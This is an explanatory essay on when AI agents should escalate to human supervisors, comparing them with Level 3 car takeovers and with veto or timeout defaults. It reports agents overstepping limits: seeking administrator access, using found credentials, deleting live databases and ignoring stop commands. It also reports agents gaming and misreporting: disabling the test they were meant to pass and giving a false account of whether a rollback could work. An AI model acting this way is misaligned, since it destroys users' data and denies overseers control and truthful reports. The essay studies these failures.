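An agent can notice that it has failed five times in a row even if it can't estimate its own confidence well. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents act on that kind of evidence. They added obstacles, such as a locked folder or a missing component, to bug-fixing tasks that agents could solve. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. On average, this took seven or eight steps out of an allowed 80.

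When the obstacle required outside help, agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, yet a third of these runs continued until they reached the 80-step limit. In one run, an agent learned by the fifth step that it had no permission to change the source folder. It then tried to gain administrator access, looked for protected passwords and disabled the test it was supposed to pass. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, so escalating at that point would have prevented them all.

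Giving agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions that made clear an unfinished task was acceptable, cut the share of runs that used all 80 steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and barely improved. The tool also led to a few premature escalations over faults that a retry would have cleared, so a rule to ask for help at the first error would work poorly. Nearly all the requests named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and tested so far, which the person taking over needs to know.

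Asking for help only after repeated failures can't catch an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing, because its commands all succeed. A second model that reviews the agent's actions might catch it, as Anthropic's auto mode caught most of the planted commands.

Auto mode blocks risky actions itself. The human testers had refused only 137 of the 937 commands it blocked. If auto mode had flagged those commands for the testers to decide, and they had answered the same way, they would have stopped 13% of the dangerous commands instead of the 89% that auto mode stops. A real escalation would come with a warning, which should make people more careful, but adding a human decision can still weaken a good automatic check. A second model can't replace a human on questions about what the user wants, because it has no more information about that than the first.

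### Too few questions, and often the wrong ones

Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* separates gaps an agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise the second kind. The researchers introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks by removing essential information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could question a simulated human, which answered only questions about those gaps.

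| Model | Database gaps asked about | Database questions that were relevant | Coding gaps asked about | Coding questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The share of gaps an agent asked about corresponds to the 80% in the worked example, and no model came close to that figure. Many of the questions agents did ask were irrelevant, so a supervisor would have had to deal with needless questions while some gaps went unmentioned. Calling those questions irrelevant may be slightly unfair to the agents, because the simulated human dismissed any question outside its list, however sensible. The gaps were also obstacles to finishing the work rather than dangers, but obstacles should be easier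 to notice than dangers.

Agents could not have asked everything at the start, either. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A supervisor who answers an agent's questions before going to a meeting has therefore answered only a fraction of those that will come up.

Agents often notice a problem and carry on anyway. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted its work. In Liu and colleagues' tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, these findings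 suggest that agents could ask for help much more often without getting better at detecting trouble. Engineers can program a Level 3 car to request a takeover whenever a sensor fails, but in a language model, recognising a problem and stopping because of it are separate behaviours, and training may produce one without the other.

It is harder for an agent to know when to ask about a rule that nobody has told it about. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks and made the goal, the background information or the constraints vague or missing. Unclear constraints reduced the share of tasks that agents finished by only 2.1 percentage points, but reduced the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73 points. Based on the questions agents asked, Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have let them finish much of the unfinished work but would not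 have prevented most of the violations. That makes sense, since an agent can keep working without knowing about a prohibition, whereas a missing goal stops it. This also limits what escalation can do, because an agent can't be expected to ask about every rule that might exist.

Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of the information-gathering runs in *PersonaCUABench*, and Claude Opus 5.5 did in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%, although users had often left requirements unstated in these tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the benchmark, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already said.

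Training can improve how well an agent asks for help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each relevant question and penalised it for each irrelevant one. The model then asked about more of the gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. A version trained only on database tasks also improved at coding tasks, so it had probably learned more than which questions to ask about databases.

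### Claude Code's questions

Data from real use look more encouraging. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to the summary that CFA UK reposted. Cosmic, a software company, gives the figures as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

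The Decoder reports that Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to obtain missing credentials in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Most of these stops helped the work progress, and only stopping for approval looks much like escalating a risky action.

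None of this shows that Claude asked in the right cases, because nobody counted how many turns in the sample (500,000 sessions, according to MarketNews) needed a human decision. If 20 turns in every 100 needed one and Claude asked in 16, all 16 could be among those 20, or none could. The comparison with interruptions doesn't help, because users who have stopped paying attention interrupt less, which makes the agent look better. Some interruptions may also be cases where Claude should have asked and the user happened to notice, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction.

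Experiments confirm that how often an agent asks questions is a poor guide to the quality of its questions. *CLEAT* (2026) compares ways of training agents to seek clarification. Agents that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they distinguished vague instructions from clear ones.

### Do past errors predict further ones?

A supervisor might also use an agent's record to judge when to step in. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask whether recent errors make further errors more likely. They distinguish action errors, where the agent attempts something that can't work, from state errors, where it makes a false claim about the project. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later it reported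 that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already looked at the code containing it.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a standard way of describing events that set off more events, as earthquakes set off aftershocks. The expected rate of errors at any moment is a baseline plus a contribution from each earlier error, which fades with time:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i(t) + \sum_{j} \sum_{t_k^{j} < t} \phi_{ij}(t - t_k^{j})$$

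Here λᵢ(t) is the rate of errors of type *i* at time *t*, and μᵢ(t) is the baseline rate. The times *tₖʲ* are those of earlier errors of type *j*, and φᵢⱼ is how much such an error still adds to the rate of type *i* after the time that has passed. One φ, for example, describes how far a failed action raises the risk of a false claim. (The full model also lets human checking reduce the rate.)

Yan and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same baseline information but no error history, using data neither had seen. The first dataset, AgentLogs, contains recordings of coding agents on GitHub. They fitted both models on 85 sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The second, ODCV-Bench, has 950 runs of agents on tasks where goals and constraints conflict. It lacks exact times, so the models predicted whether each of 9,017 decisions would include a failure,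 such as an invalid command. Of these decisions, 270 did.

| Prediction | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs: when an error occurs | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs: when it occurs and its type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench: whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A gain of 10 nats (units of log probability) over 52 errors is roughly what a model would get by assigning each error a probability one-fifth higher. Error history therefore helps predict errors, but it is far from a reliable warning.

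The evidence is also exploratory. The AgentLogs error labels are provisional, and Yan and colleagues left out sessions they couldn't fully reconstruct. Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed another error in the same session. On an earlier, smaller test set, the gain in predicting when errors occur was 1.9 nats, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard, not because one error causes the next. In that case, a supervisor could still treat a cluster as a warning, but correcting the first error might not prevent the second.

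Yan and colleagues also trained a policy that decides when to switch between human and AI control. It scored better than keeping either in charge throughout, but only in a simulation designed so that past errors raised the risk and human checking lowered it. The policy also relies on the supervisor learning of each error promptly. An unnoticed false claim would not raise the estimated risk, so the agent would look safe enough to leave alone.

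## How much time does a person need to take over, and does an agent have it to give?

An agent that asks for help in the right cases can still ask too late. The person who gets the request has to notice it, work out what has been happening, decide what to do, and do it. All of that has to fit between the request and the moment when help comes too late:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{rebuild}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le T$$

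Here *T* is the time budget, and the "rebuild" term is the time a person needs to regain situation awareness. *T* depends on how early the system alerts the person. If a problem will cause damage in ten minutes and the agent takes seven to detect it, the supervisor has three. If the agent fails to escalate, the supervisor has only the time left when they discover the problem themselves. Yan and colleagues note that such delays can let errors accumulate before anyone takes over.

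In the formula, the steps happen in sequence, but people can skip one. A startled driver may brake before looking around, which shortens the total time but makes the takeover worse, so a fast response is not always a good sign.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

The ten-second allowance that critics of Level 3 mention matches a rule in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a stopping manoeuvre, but only after at least ten seconds have passed since the request began.

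The car thus normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, and the driver can still take over while it is braking. However, the car may begin stopping at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of power.

For an event known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and it needs roughly another 160 metres to stop at the strongest braking the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. If it holds its speed for those ten seconds, it must therefore issue the request more than half a kilometre ahead.

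For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. The distance to the problem at that point can vary, but the car handles imminent collisions itself, so the driver should get only problems that leave more time to respond.

It also shortens the time the driver takes to notice the request. The car must intensify its warning within four seconds, and any film the driver is watching on the car's own screen must stop when the request begins. By contrast, an AI agent's escalation may be one more message in a window the supervisor has minimised.

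### Takeover times in experiments

Drivers usually respond in well under ten seconds. Zhang et al. (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Most of the studies measured the time until the driver first braked or steered. The average time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

Zhang et al. used 520 averages, each for one experimental condition, and the standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much those averages differ from each other. Individual drivers vary more. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and didn't include drivers who never responded.

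The slowest drivers are the most likely to crash, so an average of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that ten seconds is enough for someone who has fallen asleep. Zhang et al. warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

The comparisons within studies are more useful, because they show what makes people slower or faster.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
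| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

(The comparisons for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.)

Drivers with more time to take over use more of it. Zhang et al. explain that these drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a slower takeover may be a better one. Practice makes drivers faster, so the overall average probably underestimates how long a takeover needs in real Level 3 driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many had probably taken over a few minutes earlier, whereas an owner's last takeover might have been a year ago.

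The first touch of the brake or wheel also comes before the driver is fully in control. Several studies that Zhang et al. cite found fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a high mental workload. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane after resuming control. A driver can therefore respond to a request in three seconds and still be driving badly when the ten seconds end.

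UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a more recent Level 3 experiment that also measured collisions. Camila Correa-Julian tested 72 people in a simulator in 2025, and the probability of a collision was 6% for drivers who got a timely warning and up to 52% for those who got none. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these are not crash rates for ordinary trips. But the large gap shows that a warning helps a lot, and that drivers who have to notice the problem themselves often fail.

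Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warning, according to the summary. This fits the inequality because a warning shortens the noticing step, but busy traffic gives drivers more to take in before they can act safely.

### From seconds to minutes

Someone supervising an AI agent usually has to reconstruct much more than a driver does. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but a supervisor may have to read through an hour of searches, edits and test results, with nothing on the screen to show which of them matter.

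Research on interrupted programmers gives a rough idea of how long a person needs to take over. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions for *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011). Programmers resumed editing code within a minute in only about 10% of sessions. They usually looked through several parts of the code first. Parnin later put the typical delay before editing at ten to fifteen minutes.

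The recordings can't show what people did during that delay, and some were probably reading email. The figure is also for programmers who had written the code themselves, and a supervisor should take longer because they have to understand steps that somebody else took. But the supervisor may only need to answer one question, and can often do that without understanding the whole project.

The participants who found the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment took about as long, even though the tasks were small and nobody had interrupted them. So ten minutes seems a reasonable guess for how long a supervisor needs to take the question seriously, which is about sixty times as long as a Level 3 car gives the driver to take over.

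Most digital work can wait that long. If an agent stops before it deletes a file, the file will still be there tomorrow. Its supervisor therefore doesn't face the Level 3 driver's hardest constraint, which is that the car keeps moving while they think. Waiting slows the work, as Anthropic has found with agents that sit idle until a person answers, but an idle agent usually does no damage.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that human oversight fails if the person arrives after the consequential change. An agent's pause for approval therefore helps only if it comes before the payment goes through or the message reaches its recipient.

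Customers often can't easily find out beforehand where an agent will pause. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, mostly research papers, along with documentation and engineering notes. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only 6 clearly showed the points at which someone could stop it, and 2 clearly showed ways of recovering from a wrong action. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so typical documentation may reveal even less. Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly, but a customer can't rely on those when deciding whether an agent needs constant watching.

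### When the clock keeps running

Pausing doesn't always give a supervisor more time to decide, and it can be the wrong choice, because the situation may change while the agent waits. An agent selling a company's foreign currency can stop and ask whether to continue, but the exchange rate may fall in the meantime. An agent defending a network can ask whether to disconnect an infected computer, but the attacker may use the wait to reach the next one. A customer service agent can leave a question open, but the customer's flight still departs at six.

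The supervisor's time is also limited when the harmful action is already under way. An agent might be sending a wrong invoice to 5,000 customers at a rate of 100 a minute. A supervisor who stops it after ten minutes is too late for 1,000 customers but still spares the other 4,000. There is no single moment when help comes too late, so *T* depends on how much damage is acceptable. The supervisor also needs a stop control that works while the agent is busy.

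Finally, the agent may have stopped partway through a change, which can be worse than either the old state or the new one. For example, it may have shut down an old payment system but not yet started the replacement. The harm then grows while the agent is stopped, until someone finishes the change or reverses it.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had this kind of emergency in 2012 with ordinary trading software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a faulty update made the firm's system send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff were at work and had time to act, but they didn't understand what was wrong, and one attempted fix increased the losses by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

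### One request, three outcomes

The time a supervisor has to answer depends on where the agent stops. Suppose the developer was in her meeting at 2 p.m. when her coding agent asked about deleting a database column, and the shop planned to release its new software at 9 the next morning. If the agent stopped before the deletion, she had 19 hours to answer.

Now suppose the agent stops halfway through the change instead, and customers can no longer check out. The shop normally takes 30 orders an hour, and its owner thinks the business can accept losing at most ten, so the time budget is 20 minutes. The figures in the table are invented, except the ten minutes for rebuilding, which follows the estimate above.

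| Minutes needed | Stopped before the deletion | Stopped halfway | Stopped halfway, with a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Rebuild situation awareness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decide | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **55** | **55** | **17** |
| **Time budget** | **1,140** | **20** | **20** |

The same 55-minute response is fast enough in the first case but 35 minutes too slow in the second, where the shop loses about 27 orders. A clearer message from the agent might shorten the ten minutes of reading. But the 40 minutes in the meeting alone are twice the budget in the second case, so the agent would need a faster way to reach her.

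The phone call leaves a margin of only three minutes, so the supervisor misses the deadline if she needs 15 minutes to understand the situation instead of 10. As with drivers, the slow responses are more informative than the average. A supervisor who takes 17 minutes on average may exceed 20 quite often, so a company should ask how likely the whole response is to fit within the time available.

### Three deletions

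In three well-publicised incidents, an AI agent deleted data that mattered to somebody without asking for permission. The incidents therefore show what happens when a supervisor has to notice the problem and catch up, not how quickly people answer requests. They became news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often supervisors are too late.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had declared a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent also disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin had no chance to refuse the deletion, so reading faster would not have prevented it.

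He did have time to undo it, but the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work in this case (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin tried anyway and wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked. The agent had also fabricated data and test results earlier, according to Yan and colleagues.

This is a problem for the rebuilding step because a supervisor who arrives late often depends on the agent's account of what happened, and the agent that made the mistake may describe it wrongly. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on a recovery that was still possible.

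Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to sort out her email. The agent was built with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Goldman (2026) reports that it had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in February 2026 it started deleting messages from her real inbox without the confirmation she had told it to ask for. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the larger inbox caused the software to condense its record of the conversation. The instruction may have been lost that way.

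Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and knew at once what she wanted, so she spent very little time noticing the problem, rebuilding her understanding of the situation and deciding what to do. Acting took longer because the agent ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

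It isn't clear how much of her email Yue saved. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Yue's message to the agent suggests she interrupted it partway through. Either way, a person could have been fast enough to save at least some of the email if the stop command had worked from her phone. Because it didn't, someone on a train with only a phone couldn't have stopped the agent.

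**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. Neither the agent nor Railway's system asked anyone to confirm.

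Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which is less than a Level 3 car normally waits for its driver. Someone watching the screen might have stopped it in that time, but only if they already knew the command would affect the live database. The agent itself had apparently assumed it would affect only the test environment, so realistically nobody could have reacted fast enough.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is a quick response by most standards, and nearly seventy times too slow.

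After that, outside events kept Crane under time pressure. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

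It eventually did, and Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. But the deletion command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. As in the Replit case, someone assessing the damage got wrong information about whether the data could be recovered.

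Abdelwahab also explains that the nine seconds were avoidable. If someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. But the agent sent its command through a programming interface that deleted the volume immediately, which left people no time to respond.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). With that delay, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough, even though the agent never asked him. But someone still has to notice the deletion within two days. Crane noticed quickly because his whole business depended on the missing database. If an agent deleted an archive that nobody opens until the end of the month, the 48 hours would run out before anyone knew it was gone.

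## What should an agent do when nobody answers?

Some escalations get no answer in time because the supervisor is asleep, is in a meeting or has muted notifications. The system then needs a safe default action that it can take by itself. If its designers never chose one, its default is usually to wait forever.

### How a car stops itself

If the driver doesn't answer a takeover request, a Level 3 car defaults to a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the car standing still. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the manoeuvre normally begins at least ten seconds after the request and has three steps.

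1. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, that takes about nine seconds. The car may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention.
2. The car heads for the stopping place with the least risk in the circumstances. If it can change lanes by itself, this may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.
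3. Once the car is stationary, the system switches itself off and leaves the hazard lights on. The car doesn't move again until a person drives it.

The car also checks that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, in the last 30 seconds. In that case it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. If a driver passes out on an empty road, the car could start to stop within about a minute. By contrast, an agent that asks for its first approval two hours into a job may discover only then that its supervisor has gone home.

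A car that has stopped can't drive into anything, but if it stops in a live lane, other vehicles may hit it. At 130 km/h, a driver who notices the stopped car from 100 metres away has less than three seconds to avoid it. The car will also stay there until somebody moves it, and the person inside may have failed to respond because they were ill. Stopped cars can also obstruct other people, as Waymo's driverless cars did during a blackout in San Francisco in 2025.

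Regulators may not find out how often these stops are dangerous. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft rules for automated driving systems, points out that the draft doesn't require a report when a car stops in an unsafe place, or define what an unsafe place is. The draft calls the end state a "mitigated risk condition", which describes a car stopped in the fast lane more accurately than the usual term, "minimal risk condition".

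### Four defaults for an agent

An agent has more choices than a car, because much of its work can wait and people can reverse some of it. The agent can wait for an answer, refuse the action and continue with other work, undo what it has done, or proceed if nobody vetoes the action within a set time.

The simplest response is to hold. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, saves a paused agent's state and waits indefinitely for someone to resume it, according to its 2025 documentation. That is sensible for a toolkit, because its makers can't know how a delay will affect each customer. OpenAI's Operator, the web-browsing agent that Tang and colleagues tested, also paused on sensitive sites such as email if the user stopped watching.

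But an agent that waits for an answer can hold up other people, for example if it has locked a file they need. Its request can also go out of date. Suppose the agent asks to delete an old database column that nothing uses. Overnight, a colleague builds a report on that column, and the next morning the developer approves the deletion. Before acting on a late answer, the agent should check that the facts in its request are still true.

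An agent can instead treat silence as a no, skip the action and carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. When a company requires a person to approve a software release on the hosting service GitHub, the release fails if nobody approves it within 30 days. Claude Code's auto mode has a related rule for commands that its automated check blocks. The agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and after repeated blocks it asks the user, or the session ends if it is running in a mode with no user to ask.

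An agent that carries on may find another way to do what nobody allowed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent without permission to change a folder tried to gain administrator access. A refusal therefore has to cover the result, such as losing the column, as well as the command. The agent also has to report what it skipped, or the supervisor will think the job is complete.

Undoing suits an agent that has stopped halfway through a change, when holding would leave customers with a broken system. The agent restores the last state that worked. However, Shi and DiFranzo point out that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. Undoing can also destroy data. If an agent restores a shop's database to its 2 p.m. state, it deletes every order placed since then. Somebody should decide in advance which changes the agent may reverse without approval,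 and test that the reversal works.

The remaining option is to announce the action, allow a veto period, and go ahead if nobody objects. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank included this in the ten levels of automation they proposed in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which are unrelated to the driving levels. At their level 5, the computer chooses an action but carries it out only if a human approves, so an unanswered message blocks it. At level 6, the computer tells the human in time to stop the action, and goes ahead if nobody answers.

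Governments use veto periods too. A UN forum adopted an international regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The treaty's members have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do, according to the formal notice (United Nations, 2026).

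That arrangement is reasonable because governments have officials who read such notices, and six months gives them time to decide. An agent can often confirm only that it sent a message, so it can't tell a supervisor who agrees from one who hasn't looked. The records will show no objection in either case, and a company could mistake unread messages for evidence that its agent makes good decisions. A veto period is best kept for actions that someone can reverse, or for cases where refusing would do more harm than a mistake.

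### The agents that managed meetings

Researchers ran into these problems with office agents in 2000. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe Electric Elves, a system that helped their research group at the University of Southern California organise its days. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could tell colleagues that its user was running late, delay or cancel a meeting, volunteer the user to give a talk, and order lunch.

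The first version of the agent Friday learned from its user's past answers when to ask and when to decide alone. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted their time at the meeting because the user hadn't answered, so Friday had told them nothing.

The researchers then added a time-out. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but there were still some dramatic failures. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

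The time-out returned the decision to Friday in exactly the cases where Friday had learned to leave it to the user. Friday was no better informed after five minutes of silence. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it escalates because it is unsure and then goes ahead because nobody replied.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan that can pass a decision back and forth several times. They write H when the human has control and A when the agent does. D is an action that extends the deadline, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. The old time-out is H(5)A, in which the agent asks the human, waits five minutes and then decides. Under HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting to give the human more time to answer, and decides only if there is still no reply.

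To compare such plans, an agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what waiting costs, and what moving the deadline costs and achieves. If the agent waits until time *T* and then decides for itself, the expected value is:

$$EU = \int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A - W(T)]\int_T^\infty p(t)\,dt$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *W(t)* is the total loss from waiting until then. *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, both constant in this version. The part before the plus sign covers replies that come in time, and the rest covers late or missing replies.

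Scerri and colleagues used this model to compare plans for a user who might miss a meeting. They based reply times on experience with the system, where users took about five minutes to answer at their computers and about an hour on a handheld device.

| Meeting and user | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait for ever | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
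| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses, such as 200 quadrillion units, are unrealistic for a late meeting. They come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so only the other columns are worth comparing in detail. In those columns, asking first helps a lot when the user is at their desk. When the user is away and the meeting is large, asking is no better than deciding at once, because a reply would probably come too late.

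Postponing the meeting made little difference in the first case and was harmful in the others. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. Someone who is about to answer doesn't need it, and if a reply is unlikely, the agent will probably suffer the harm of the delay without getting an answer.

Today's agents can also give a supervisor more time to answer. A coding agent could postpone a software release, and a travel-booking agent could reserve a seat on a later flight while it waits for permission to rebook. Such delays need a limit, because each one inconveniences somebody. The revised Friday could postpone the same meeting no more than three times.

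Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the revised agents never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. That is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and some people changed their habits to suit the system, coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

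A complicated planner may not be necessary, either. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would give the next research talk, and circumstances varied little between auctions. Using records of three past auctions, the researchers compared their planner with three lines of code that waited until a fixed deadline for a human decision, then let the agent decide. Bidding had lasted days, and the two methods closed the auctions within hours of each other. So a fixed deadline can work well if someone has chosen it for that kind of decision.

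### How long to wait

Suppose replies arrive at a constant rate *r* per minute, so the average wait is 1/*r* minutes. Each minute of delay reduces the value of the outcome by *w*, and a human decision is worth *G* more than the default. The agent asks, waits up to *T* minutes, and takes the default if nobody has replied.

The chance of a reply within *T* minutes is 1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>, so the expected benefit is *G* times that. The wait ends when the reply comes or the time runs out, and on average it lasts (1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>)/*r* minutes. Subtracting the cost of those minutes gives the gain over taking the default at once:

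$$G(1-e^{-rT}) - \frac{w}{r}(1-e^{-rT}) = \left(G - \frac{w}{r}\right)(1-e^{-rT})$$

The term *w*/*r* is the average loss from waiting for a reply. Waiting is worthwhile only if *G* exceeds this loss, whatever time limit the agent uses. The agent should therefore wait until it gets an answer if *G* is larger, and take the default immediately if not. Scerri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their more general model. Once a human has the decision, the agent should leave it with them indefinitely if the chance of a reply stays constant over time and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate.

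Suppose *G* is $100 and *w* is $2 a minute. If the supervisor takes an average of 20 minutes to reply, waiting costs an average of $40, so the agent should wait. If she takes an average of eight hours, waiting costs $960, so the agent should take the default. The two options are equally good when the average reply takes 50 minutes.

| Longest time the agent will wait | Gain if replies average 20 minutes | Gain if replies average 8 hours |
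|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $38 | −$35 |
| 1 hour | $57 | −$101 |
| 8 hours | $60 | −$544 |
| No limit | $60 | −$860 |

The rule assumes a constant reply rate, so the silence so far doesn't change how much longer the supervisor is likely to take. It can therefore keep an agent waiting after an hour of silence from someone who usually answers in 20 minutes. In practice, that silence suggests that she has gone. A more general test is that another minute is worth waiting if the chance of a reply in that minute, multiplied by *G*, exceeds the loss from waiting that minute. Once this is no longer true and won't become true again, the agent should take the default, which can justify a fixed deadline.

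Replies often become less likely as time passes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the supervisor is at her desk and a 20% chance that she has gone home. She takes an average of 20 minutes to reply if she is at her desk and eight hours if she has gone home. After 40 minutes of silence, the chance that she is at her desk has fallen to about 37%. Waiting another minute is then worth slightly less than the $2 it costs, so the agent should stop waiting at about that point.

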